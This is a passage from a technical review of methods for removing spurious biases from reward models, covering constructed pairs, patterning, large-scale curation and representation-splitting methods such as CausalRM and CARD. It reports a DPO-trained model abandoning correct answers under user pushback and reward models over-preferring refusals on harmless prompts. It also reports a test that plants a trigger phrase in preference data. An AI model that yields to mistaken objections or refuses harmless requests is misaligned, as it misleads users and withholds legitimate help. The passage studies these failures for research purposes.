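Rewriting models can also introduce their own cues. Verhoeven and colleagues found that a reward model trained on PRISM favoured answers from certain language models, so it could probably recognise rewrites too. This does little harm in ties with fair labels, because the rewritten version wins half the time and training reduces any weight on the rewriting model's style.

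Crome's causal pairs have no such protection, because the improved version always wins and the degraded version always loses. These effects cancel only if there are equally many improved and degraded versions and both carry the same traces of the rewriting model. If the rewritten answer wins 60% of the causal pairs that remain after filtering, its style predicts the winner as accurately as length did in the length-only example. The neutral pairs counteract this if the traces are the same under every question. They help less with a cue that depends on the question, such as the rewriting model's tendency to repeat the user's wording.

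Both ways of choosing constructed pairs can make these problems worse. Pure margin selection picks the ties whose answers the model scores most differently, and a damaged rewrite can cause a large difference. Crome's filter keeps the causal pairs that a baseline reward model gets wrong, including pairs whose "degraded" answer is no worse. The experiments on selecting ties don't show this problem because their ties were exact by construction.

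Edits made by ordinary code avoid most of this problem. A script that deletes emojis or Markdown symbols can't lose a fact from the text or add new phrasing, and swapping fields in a hotel profile is just as safe. But no script can make an answer less flattering or more concise while keeping its content. For those features, developers could pass both answers through the rewriting model, so that both have its style, and then have people check a sample for lost content. The checkers' biases would still affect which pairs pass as ties.

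## Reweighting pairs by their measured effect on bias

Patterning measures how each existing preference pair affects a chosen set of benchmark losses, turns these effects into weights, and retrains the reward model on the weighted pairs. Because it adds no text, it avoids the errors and tendencies that a rewriting model introduces into constructed pairs.

Wang and Murfet (2026) developed the idea on small networks in *Patterning*. In one experiment, they trained transformers to classify bracket sequences, using data that two rules fitted perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to nest correctly, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Reweighting the training sequences changed how many of the trained networks followed each rule. A reward model that can fit its data partly by content and partly by style poses a similar problem. Wang and colleagues applied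 patterning to such a model, with 9 billion parameters, in September 2026.

### How one pair affects a benchmark loss

Patterning starts from a reward model trained in the ordinary way. It requires a susceptibility for each training pair, which is the rate at which a benchmark loss would change if training put slightly more weight on that pair and slightly less on the others. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used susceptibilities to study small language models.

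Measuring these rates by retraining would take one run per pair. Wang and colleagues instead sample many reward models close to the trained one and look at which losses rise and fall together. The probability of drawing a model with parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_j \rho_j\,\ell_j(\theta)\Big)$$

times a factor that keeps the samples near the trained model. Here $\ell_j$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on pair $j$, $\rho_j$ is the pair's weight, which starts at 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low training loss. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO.)

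Raising $\rho_m$ makes models with a high loss on pair $m$ less probable and models with a low loss more probable. If $B$ is a benchmark loss and angle brackets denote an average over the sampled models, differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \langle B\rangle}{\partial \rho_m} = -\beta\big(\langle B\,\ell_m\rangle - \langle B\rangle\langle \ell_m\rangle\big) = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(B,\ell_m).$$

The second term in the middle expression comes from renormalising the probabilities. To keep the total weight fixed, the method compares each pair with the average training loss $\bar\ell$ and defines the susceptibility as

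$$\chi_m = -\mathrm{Cov}(B,\;\ell_m - \bar\ell).$$

A negative susceptibility means that more weight on the pair would lower the benchmark loss.

The length-only model provides a check of the formula. With 100 pairs and $\beta = 1$, its sampled weight is centred on 0.41, with a variance of about 0.042. A higher weight lowers the loss on a training pair whose chosen answer is longer and raises the loss on a benchmark pair whose rejected answer is longer. The two losses have a covariance of about −0.010, so the formula predicts that counting that training pair twice will raise the benchmark loss by 0.010. Refitting the model with the pair counted twice raises it by 0.00995.

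For a 9-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues drew the samples by continuing gradient descent with random noise and a pull back toward the trained parameters. The estimates took about 2,000 hours of computation on Nvidia B200 processors. No theorem guarantees that this kind of sampling is accurate for large networks, so the estimates have to be judged by the results of training the model with the resulting pair weights.

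### From effects to weights

The susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$ with one row per benchmark loss and one column per training pair. If $s$ lists the changes in the pairs' weights, the benchmark losses change, to first order, in proportion to $\chi s$. A developer picks a target $\tau$, a list of desired changes in the losses, and solves for $s$. With far more pairs than losses there are many solutions, and patterning takes the one with the smallest sum of squares:

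$$s = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}\tau, \qquad \rho_j = 1 + \alpha s_j.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention.

This example uses two benchmark losses, on RM-Bench's Easy and Hard comparisons, and three training pairs. In the first pair the longer answer won, in the second the shorter one won, and in the third the answers have the same length but one of them is false. The table shows made-up susceptibilities and the weights they give for two targets with $\alpha = 1.5$.

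| | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Same length, one false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility of Easy loss | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Susceptibility of Hard loss | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Weights for target "Easy +1, Hard −1" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weights for target "Easy 0, Hard −1" | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both targets take weight away from the pair that rewards length. The first moves that weight to the pair that rewards brevity, and the second to the pair that teaches the model to spot a falsehood.

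Wang and colleagues chose targets like the first one because less reliance on style should lower Easy accuracy. Their three-loss target is +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard, with $\alpha = 250$. They picked these values after trying a range of targets and strengths.

At high strengths some weights become negative. With $\alpha = 6$, the first pair in the example gets a weight of −1 under either target. The method then swaps the chosen and rejected answers and uses a weight of 1, which Wang and colleagues call a heuristic. On pairs that the model already ranks confidently, the swap pushes the reward gap down much harder than the negative weight would. At a gap of 3, the negative weight would push it down with a factor of 0.047, while the swapped pair does so with a factor of 0.953, about 20 times as much.

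The method is also derived for infinitesimal changes in weight, but the changes it makes are large. Under the three-loss target, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3% of the pairs have their labels swapped. Wang and colleagues accept that for changes this large the theory gives only a direction, and that its usefulness is an empirical finding.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

The training data were 74,508 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public mixture of several datasets. The second target has fifteen losses, one each for Easy, Normal and Hard in five categories: chat, code, mathematics, dangerous prompts that a model should refuse, and harmless prompts that it should answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds, with the change from ordinary training in brackets.

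| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 (−14.0) | 69.1 (−1.5) | 56.6 (+14.2) | 66.4 (−0.4) | 76.0 (−1.4) |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 (−5.6) | 71.2 (+0.6) | 52.6 (+10.2) | 68.6 (+1.7) | 73.1 (−4.3) |

The standard errors of the changes are between 0.4 and 1.4 points, so the gains on Hard are much larger than the noise. Those gains are about as large as the best published result for SteerRM (13.2 points, on a different model), which suppresses formatting features in an already trained reward model. The three-loss target cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17 without improving overall accuracy.

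The averages combine very different results across categories. In chat, the three-loss target removed almost all of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, taking Easy from 90.5% to 65.5% and Hard from 29.9% to 65.9%. In code, Easy stayed at 73% and Hard at 29%. The fifteen-loss target specified a bigger change in code than in any other category, but code accuracy still moved by only about 2 points on both Easy and Hard, which is within the noise. Either the Skywork data contain few pairs that could correct a style bias in code, or the estimates failed to identify them.

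The three-loss weights mostly adjust for length. Pairs with a longer chosen answer tend to get lower weights, with a correlation of −0.23. The weights also correlate weakly with bullet points and headings, but these correlations nearly disappear among pairs whose answers have similar lengths.

Wang and colleagues also tried weights that depend only on the difference in word count, which helps show whether the 2,000 hours of computation found anything that a word count wouldn't. In a single run, these weights raised Hard to 72.0%, lowered Easy to 46.3%, and reduced RewardBench 2 by 9.4 points. The resulting model was strongly biased toward short answers. But the team set the scale of the weights by a fixed formula instead of tuning it, and they acknowledge that a different scale might give a stable trade-off. The experiment therefore rules out one crude length correction but doesn't show how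 a well-tuned one would compare.

### The collapse on harmless prompts

The three-loss target greatly reduced Easy and Normal accuracy in one RM-Bench category, a set of 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The model should prefer a real answer to a refusal on these prompts. Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% and Normal from 92.2% to 75.4%, while Hard rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. Hard accuracy is now well above Easy, so the correction overshot here and the model favours the shorter or plainer response.

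Wang and colleagues used the weights to trace the damage. Since a real answer is usually much longer than a refusal, they looked for training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long. They found 2,112, under 3% of the data. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights, so retraining taught the model to prefer the refusal in those pairs. Nearly all came from harmless prompts with suspicious wording in WildGuard, a safety dataset.

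Pairs with an equally lopsided difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length accounts for about 60% of the drop in these weights and the rest is specific to refusals.

To test the explanation, the team set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again over five seeds. The drop on Easy comparisons in this category shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the drop on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, slightly more than before, and the drop on RewardBench 2 was still 1.4 points. Reweighting these pairs therefore caused about two-thirds of the collapse and contributed nothing to the debiasing.

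The three-loss target pooled all categories, so it rewarded an increase in Easy loss in any category. With fifteen losses, the damage to the harmless prompts was only 1.7 points on Easy. This kind of ablation is possible because every change in the model's training can be traced to a particular pair that someone can read, though it still needed a benchmark category that showed the damage.

It is less clear whether the weights are right for pairs from Magpie Ultra, which make up about 30% of the data. In this synthetic dataset, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answers and a base model wrote the rejected ones. More weight on these pairs would mostly lower the RM-Bench losses, but it would lower Easy losses more than the others, so the fifteen-loss target gives these pairs less weight. As in the three-pair example, targeting worse Easy performance can reduce the weight on useful pairs.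 But some of the rejected answers contain stray formatting markers from chat transcripts, which would let a reward model pick the winner without judging the content, so less weight may be right for some of the pairs.

### The same weights on other models

Wang and colleagues also used the weights computed on Gemma 2 9B to train three other models. The table shows the change from ordinary training, in points, averaged over five seeds.

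| Model | Target | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Three losses | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Three losses | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three losses | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fifteen losses | −9.3 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Fifteen losses | −1.1 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fifteen losses | −3.9 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

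The three-loss weights work about as well on other Gemma models as on the original, so a developer could estimate them once and reuse them within the family, even on a model three times the size. On Llama, the gain on Hard is 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, so it could be close to zero. The weights evidently reflect how a Gemma model learns from the data.

The fifteen-loss target lowers every model's RewardBench 2 score by at least 4 points, including Llama's, even though it brings Llama very little benefit on Hard. So the damage carries over between models more reliably than the benefit, probably because this target swaps the labels of 18.1% of the pairs, which would hurt any model trained on them.

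### RM-Bench as both target and test

RM-Bench both defines the target and measures success. Wang and colleagues used all 1,327 of its prompts to estimate the susceptibilities, held out no examples, and chose the three-loss target by its effect on RM-Bench accuracy. The transfer experiments use new models but the same prompts.

This is a milder problem than training on the test set. The reward model never trains on an RM-Bench answer, and information from the benchmark reaches it only through the pair weights. Under the three-loss target, these weights combine three rows of susceptibilities, each averaged over thousands of comparisons, so they can encode little about individual prompts. The gain would probably hold on new prompts built in the same way. Estimating the susceptibilities on half of the prompts and measuring accuracy on the other half would test this directly, with little work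 compared with the rest of the project.

It's harder to tell whether the gain holds for answers that didn't come from RM-Bench's rewriting recipe. The pooled target fixed the problem in chat but had no effect on code, so a correction doesn't automatically spread even from one part of the benchmark to another.

RewardBench 2 has different prompts and answers, but the team describe it as a validation set because they consulted it when choosing targets and strengths. It doesn't test style bias, so it can only show whether the correction did harm elsewhere, and both main targets did some harm. The fifteen-loss target improved overall RM-Bench accuracy but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by more than twice as much, which is what one would expect from fitting a benchmark too closely. A milder target (+4, −1 and −2, at $\alpha = 100$) raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points and changed RewardBench 2 accuracy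 by −0.2, with a standard error of 0.6. It looks like the best of the three for someone who wants less length bias without other damage.

### Curating 26 million pairs

Companies usually deal with bad preference data by collecting more and checking the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this on the largest scale published so far in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathering 40 million public preference pairs and keeping 26 million.

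The first stage of their procedure produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, human annotators verified a small set of pairs using search engines and code execution. The team trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it got wrong, and pulled similar pairs from the unverified pool. Language models then labelled these, with comparable human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. In the second stage, which involved no human annotators, the reward model screened the remaining millions of pairs, and language models relabelled those where its prediction differed from the original label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, served as another check.

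The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this collection scores 97.0% on RM-Bench's Easy level, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard, and 84.1% on RewardBench 2. Its RM-Bench scores are all high, whereas patterning lowered one to raise another, which suggests that this model judges content better. The base model matters too. Qwen3 8B, trained on the same pairs, scores 91.9%, 85.7% and 70.1%, a 22-point drop from Easy to Hard. The team selected checkpoints during curation by their accuracy on human-verified pairs, so RM-Bench is a more independent test here than it is for patterning.

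The dataset's size, 26 million pairs, contributed less than one might expect. In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set brought no improvement, which is consistent with the theory that more pairs from the same source don't remove a bias. A model trained on 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also compared ways of checking labels. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4, and annotators who followed the full protocol, with guidelines and tools, raised it by 3.2.

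Curation also swapped labels. An experimental version of the Llama model was trained with additional pairs from the discarded pool, with the chosen and rejected responses reversed, and its Hard score rose to 93.5%. People or language models had judged the original labels wrong. Patterning swaps a label because of the pair's estimated effect on a benchmark loss, so the original label may be correct, as it was for the harmless prompts in WildGuard.

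Patterning could be combined with curation by running it on a curated dataset. Curation needs no list of biases, but it can only remove labels that annotators or language models recognise as wrong. Wang and colleagues cite work that still found biases such as length and sycophancy in reward models including the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

### Sycophancy with no sycophantic pairs

To counter length bias, a method can give more weight to the roughly 40% of preference pairs in which the shorter answer wins. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a bias for which pairs that go against it are much harder to find. They studied models trained with DPO, not reward models.

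The bias is a tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The team asked each model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer, then challenged the answer in eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

Its DPO data, about 260,000 pairs, contain no visible cause. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, and the team found none in which a model gave way to a mistaken objection. A language-model judge found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with an opinion the user held. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time.

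The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Under the same test, the large model gives way in 13.6% of cases and the small one in 0.6%. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way in 38% of cases, and reversing the labels lowered this to 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate.

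Blank and colleagues then tried to find the responsible pairs with probe-based data attribution. This method averages the change in the model's internal activations from before to after DPO on the test questions, then removes the training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ in the direction most similar to that change. In earlier work by other researchers, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs, almost a quarter of the data, did not reduce sycophancy.

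A second method ranked pairs by how strongly an instruction to yield to social pressure would favour the chosen answer. Under OLMo's own training settings, the 25,000 highest-ranked pairs made a model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did, and removing the highest-ranked pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. On another dataset, which doesn't pair a strong writer's answer with a weak writer's, the same ranking identified pairs that increased sycophancy.

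Training on far less data did lower the rate. A model trained on 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen writers was as sycophantic as the finished OLMo model, at 31%. The rate was 27% with 50,000 pairs and 14% with 10,000, which is close to the starting rate. But learning of the intended preferences declined in much the same way, so discarding pairs at random does not solve the problem.

The increase depends on how the user objects. When the objection named a specific wrong option, OLMo gave way about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The evidence is also limited to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one type of test.

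These failures don't show how well patterning would work. Both attribution methods keep or drop whole pairs, whereas patterning can make small changes to every pair's weight, which suits a signal spread thinly over the data. But a susceptibility measures a pair's effect relative to the average pair's, so if all pairs pushed the model toward sycophancy equally, every susceptibility would be zero and no reweighting could help. If their effects differed only slightly, the inversion would have to amplify the differences, along with the errors in them. Wang and Murfet note both properties of the inversion.

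OLMo's data are a little less uniform. In the other half, GPT-4.1 picked the winners from answers by 23 different models. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 21%, so shifting weight toward it should help somewhat. Blank and colleagues recommend acting earlier, by making sure the models that write the chosen and rejected answers are about equally sycophantic.

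## Separating spurious features inside the model's representation

Reweighting and constructed pairs change the data a reward model trains on, but the trained model's score can still depend on anything in $h(x,y)$, the vector that represents a prompt and answer. Other methods keep the original pairs and either restrict the score to one part of this vector or penalise the information the vector contains about a spurious feature.

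### Product of experts, ODIN and InfoRM

Wei Shen, Rui Zheng and colleagues applied product-of-experts training to length bias in 2023. One expert learns to score quality and another learns to score length. Multiplying the experts' odds amounts to adding their reward gaps, so the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{quality}} + \Delta_{\text{length}}\big).$$

After training, developers discard the length expert. In the length-only example, where the longer answer wins 60% of pairs, if the length expert has a weight of 0.41, the quality expert cannot reduce the loss further by using length. But the loss depends only on the sum of the experts' outputs, so weights on length of 0.21 in one expert and 0.20 in the other fit equally well. The method relies on the experts' design to divide the weight correctly. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward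 Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that this approach lacks a theoretical justification and works only for biases that can be expressed as a number.

ODIN, which Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains two linear heads on the same representation. A penalty pushes the scores of one head to correlate with length and those of the other not to, and ODIN keeps only the second head. Li and colleagues object that this kind of penalty measures only linear correlation. For example, a head that scores short, medium and long answers 0, 1 and 0 can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it.

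InfoRM, introduced by Yuchun Miao, Sen Zhang and colleagues in 2024, does not require the developer to know that length is the problem, unlike product of experts and ODIN. It replaces the representation with a short random code whose mean and variance depend on $h$, and penalises the code's distribution for differing from a standard normal. This penalty is an upper bound on the information the code contains about $h$, so training should keep only information that lowers the preference loss enough to offset the penalty. Li and colleagues point out that this objective does not constrain the bias itself. In the length-only example, length lowers the loss, so the code may well keep it.

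### How CausalRM splits the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends InfoRM with a second code. Its method, CausalRM, encodes the representation $h$ as 128 "causal" numbers, $z^c$, and 512 "non-causal" ones, $z^{nc}$. A linear reward head computes the score from $z^c$ alone. Both codes have a bottleneck penalty like InfoRM's, and a linear decoder reconstructs $h$ from the two together, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

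An adversarial head, $a$, tries to predict the preferred answer from $z^{nc}$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log\sigma\big(a(z^{nc}_{\text{chosen}}) - a(z^{nc}_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The head learns to lower this loss, while the encoder learns to raise it. A gradient reversal layer, a device that Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, makes both happen in one backward pass. The layer sits between $z^{nc}$ and the adversarial head. It leaves values unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. In a single update, the parameters receive these gradients:

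| Parameters | Sources of their gradient |
|---|---|
| Reward head | Preference loss |
| Adversarial head | Adversarial loss |
| Decoder | Reconstruction loss |
| Layers producing $z^c$ | Preference loss, reconstruction loss, bottleneck penalty on $z^c$ |
| Layers producing $z^{nc}$ | Reversed adversarial loss, reconstruction loss, bottleneck penalty on $z^{nc}$ |
| Language model underneath | All of these losses, with the adversarial one reversed |

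Suppose $z^{nc}$ is a single number, 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one, and the adversarial head multiplies it by 0.8. The gap between the head's two scores is 0.8, so the factor $1-\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.31. With a learning rate of 1 and no loss weights, the head's multiplier rises to 1.11, which widens its gap on this pair. The reversed gradient moves the two code values closer together, to about 0.75 and 0.25, whereas the ordinary gradient would push them further apart. This makes the pair harder for the head to rank.

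In the experiments, the preference loss has a weight of 1, the adversarial loss 0.05, and the reconstruction loss and both bottleneck penalties 0.001 each.

### Where a predictive spurious feature ends up

The adversarial loss removes information that predicts the preference label from $z^{nc}$, and this includes spurious features, because they predict the label in training. In the length-only example, an adversarial head with access to length lowers its loss from 0.693 to 0.673, so the reversed gradient pushes length out of $z^{nc}$. The preference loss pulls length into $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. The two losses therefore separate features by whether they predict the label, rather than by whether they are causal or spurious.

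Only the bottleneck on $z^c$ counteracts this. It can remove length if correctness already explains the labels, because length then adds no predictive information. But if length helps predict the labels beyond what correctness explains, the bottleneck is no more likely to remove it than any other useful feature.

Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are identifiable, meaning that a learned code can match them up to an invertible transformation. But the theorem assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and that the learned code has the same distribution in all of them. It also assumes that the environments vary enough and that the causal factors are the smallest summary sufficient for predicting the reward. CausalRM's loss has no term that compares environments, so training doesn't enforce the same distribution across them,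 and the support for the method comes from its experiments rather than the theorem.

### CausalRM on mathematics and dialogue

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. For dialogue, they trained a similar model on Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The baselines include GoalRM, which trains the representation with a contrastive loss, and InfoRM. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over benchmarks and three runs.

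| Reward model | Maths, same source | Maths, other sources | Dialogue, same source | Dialogue, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 |

CausalRM scored 2 to 3 points higher than ordinary training, with standard deviations of at most 0.3 for its averages. The ordinary model scored higher on the MATH benchmark (60.2% against 58.4%) and slightly higher on ASDiv and SHP. The other mathematics sources come from outside the training distribution but appear easier, since every model scored higher on them.

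After PPO, the policy trained with CausalRM gave the right final answer to 74.0% of the same-source mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 66.9% for the starting policy. With InfoRM, accuracy fell to 48.0%, largely because the policy often left out the box required around its final answer. In same-source dialogue comparisons, a judge model preferred the CausalRM policy 54.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's policy 12.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. Two other judge models also favoured CausalRM.

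Training CausalRM took 6.5 hours on the mathematics data, and ordinary training took 6.2.

The comparison with InfoRM probably overstates the value of the second code. Yang and colleagues ran InfoRM with its recommended bottleneck weight of 0.1, a hundred times CausalRM's 0.001, although they found that CausalRM got worse at 0.01. An ablation without the split matches InfoRM's score on each of the seven mathematics benchmarks, so the two were probably the same run. If both implementations scale the penalty the same way, part of the 4-point gain that they credit to the split may come from the weaker bottleneck.

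### Length and a planted phrase

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped correct mathematics solutions by length and computed the average reward in each group. Since all the solutions were correct, the averages should be about equal. Their standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for CRM, a 2025 method by Chaoqi Wang, Zhuokai Zhao and colleagues that penalises dependence of the score on a named attribute. The developers had specified length as the bias for ODIN and CRM, but not for CausalRM, and nobody had added a length bias to CausalRM's data. The other baselines mostly penalised long solutions, the opposite of the usual bias in chat.

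A reward model could also get a flat curve by responding weakly to everything. Yang and colleagues checked for this by changing only the final answer in 700 correct solutions. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, the ordinary model's in 65.0% and InfoRM's in 29.1%. CausalRM was therefore less sensitive to length and more sensitive to the answer. Changing wrong answers into right ones gave nearly identical percentages.

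The dialogue test used a planted phrase, "Sure, here is the response:". Yang and colleagues first trained the underlying language model to produce it, then added it to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the preference data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test data, each answer got the phrase with probability 0.3, whether or not it was the better one. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the change from training the same method on clean data.

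| Reward model | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 (−11.4) | 53.9 (−5.8) |
| GoalRM | 62.2 (−8.9) | 56.9 (−3.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8 (−4.0) | 57.3 (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6 (−1.7) | 61.2 (−1.1) |

If the test added the phrase to each answer independently, exactly one answer had it in 42% of pairs. A reward model that always preferred the answer with the phrase would get half of those pairs right, and with the ordinary model's usual accuracy on the rest, it would score about 62%. The ordinary model scored 59.2%, which suggests that it preferred the answer with the phrase in nearly all of those pairs. CausalRM barely used the phrase, and it also scored higher than ODIN (66.7%) and CRM (67.1%), even though both were given the phrase as the feature to correct for.

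This result is better than CausalRM's loss would lead us to expect. The phrase was an excellent predictor of the label and takes very little information to encode, so the preference loss should have led the model to encode it in $z^c$, and the bottleneck should have let it through. In the ablations, removing the adversarial head lowered accuracy to 67.3%. Removing both bottleneck penalties, while keeping the split and adversarial head, lowered it to 46.0%, far below ordinary training. The bottlenecks therefore matter a great deal, but it isn't clear why they would remove this phrase and keep the features that people care about. Until someone explains or replicates the result, it's hard to say which other biases CausalRM would remove.

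Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but a stock opening doesn't express agreement with any of the user's beliefs. The test also uses the same phrase as the training data, so it measures whether the reward model learned that cue, not how it handles a new one.

### CARD's model of where text comes from

CausalRM's theorem needs a variable that shifts the spurious features and leaves the rest alone. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, build their method, CARD, around such a variable. They assume that a prompt and answer, together called $T$, come from hidden variables through an invertible function,

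$$T = g(Z_C, Z_S).$$

The developer also observes a surrogate $S$, such as the answer's length or the presence of a phrase. The spurious variables $Z_S$ depend on $S$, and the bias-free variables $Z_C$ are independent of it. The variables can otherwise influence one another. For example, an answer's content can affect its style.

The aim is to learn a code $\hat Z_C$ that is an invertible transformation of $Z_C$. It would then contain everything in $Z_C$ and nothing from $Z_S$. Ng and colleagues' first theorem states that a model of the same form recovers such a code if it matches the joint distribution of $T$ and $S$ and the following assumptions hold:

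- Invertibility: $g$ never maps two different settings of the hidden variables to the same text, so the text contains enough information to recover them.
- Independence: the distribution of $Z_C$ is the same for every value of $S$.
- Sufficient variability: take any set of hidden values with nonzero measure that $Z_C$ alone doesn't define. Its probability must differ between at least two values of $S$.

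The proof is by contradiction. The learned code has the same distribution for every value of $S$, so the set of hidden values that lead to any given set of codes must also have the same probability for every $S$. If the code depended on $Z_S$, at least one of these sets of hidden values could not be defined using $Z_C$ alone, and sufficient variability would require its probability to change with $S$.

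Sufficient variability is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose $Z_S$ is an answer's wordiness, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 when $S=0$ and 1 when $S=1$. Wordiness varies with $S$, but the probability that it lies between 0 and 1 is 34% in both cases, so the assumption fails. A code that recorded only the distance of wordiness from 0.5 would have the same distribution for both values of $S$, even though it depends only on wordiness. More values of $S$ would rule out this code. But by Lyapunov's convexity theorem, if the spurious variables are continuous, there is always some set that has the same probability under every one of a finite number of values of $S$, so the assumption as written can't hold for them.

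A more practical problem is that the independence criterion can misclassify features. If the surrogate $S$ is length and longer answers tend to be more correct, the definition counts correctness as spurious because it isn't independent of length. The definition also counts spurious features unrelated to $S$ as bias-free, so flattery that is equally common in long and short answers stays in $\hat Z_C$, where the reward model can still use it.

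### Replacing the surrogate with many annotators

Ng and colleagues also have a theorem for developers who can't name the bias. It uses rewards from several annotators, where each reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. If one annotator cares about correctness and length and another cares about correctness and flattery, they share only correctness.

This theorem no longer requires $g$ to be invertible, but it makes other assumptions. Different parameters must produce different reward distributions, as they do for a normal distribution. The hidden variables and the annotators' weights on them must both vary in every direction. For the weights, this requires at least as many different weight vectors as there are hidden variables. Among annotators who use the same variables, the weights must not all satisfy the same linear relation. For example, these annotators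 can't all value correctness exactly twice as much as clarity.

These conditions identify only the variables that all annotators share. These are the bias-free variables only if every annotator uses all the bias-free variables and no spurious variable influences everyone. A larger group makes the second requirement easier to meet, since one annotator who is indifferent to length is enough to exclude length, but it makes the first harder, since one who never checks facts is enough to exclude correctness. A bias that everyone has, such as trusting a confident tone, would be mistaken for a genuine value. Ng and colleagues don't test this version.

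### CARD's training and tests

CARD learns the code before it looks at any preference labels. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses text into a random code and reconstructs the text from it. A pretrained BERT model reads the text, small networks produce $\hat Z_C$ and $\hat Z_S$, and a pretrained GPT-2 model generates the reconstruction. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(T\mid \hat Z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat Z\mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z\mid S)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat Z_C, S),$$

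where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ here set the weights of the last two terms. The middle term keeps the codes close to a learned distribution in which only the spurious part changes with $S$. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. In theory, the other two terms are enough with unlimited data and a flexible model, but Ng and colleagues found that HSIC helps with limited data.

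A small network then learns to score answers from $\hat Z_C$ with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Because the preference labels aren't used to learn the code, they can't make it encode a spurious feature that predicts them, as they can in CausalRM.

In simulations with known hidden variables and a two-valued surrogate, the learned and true bias-free variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

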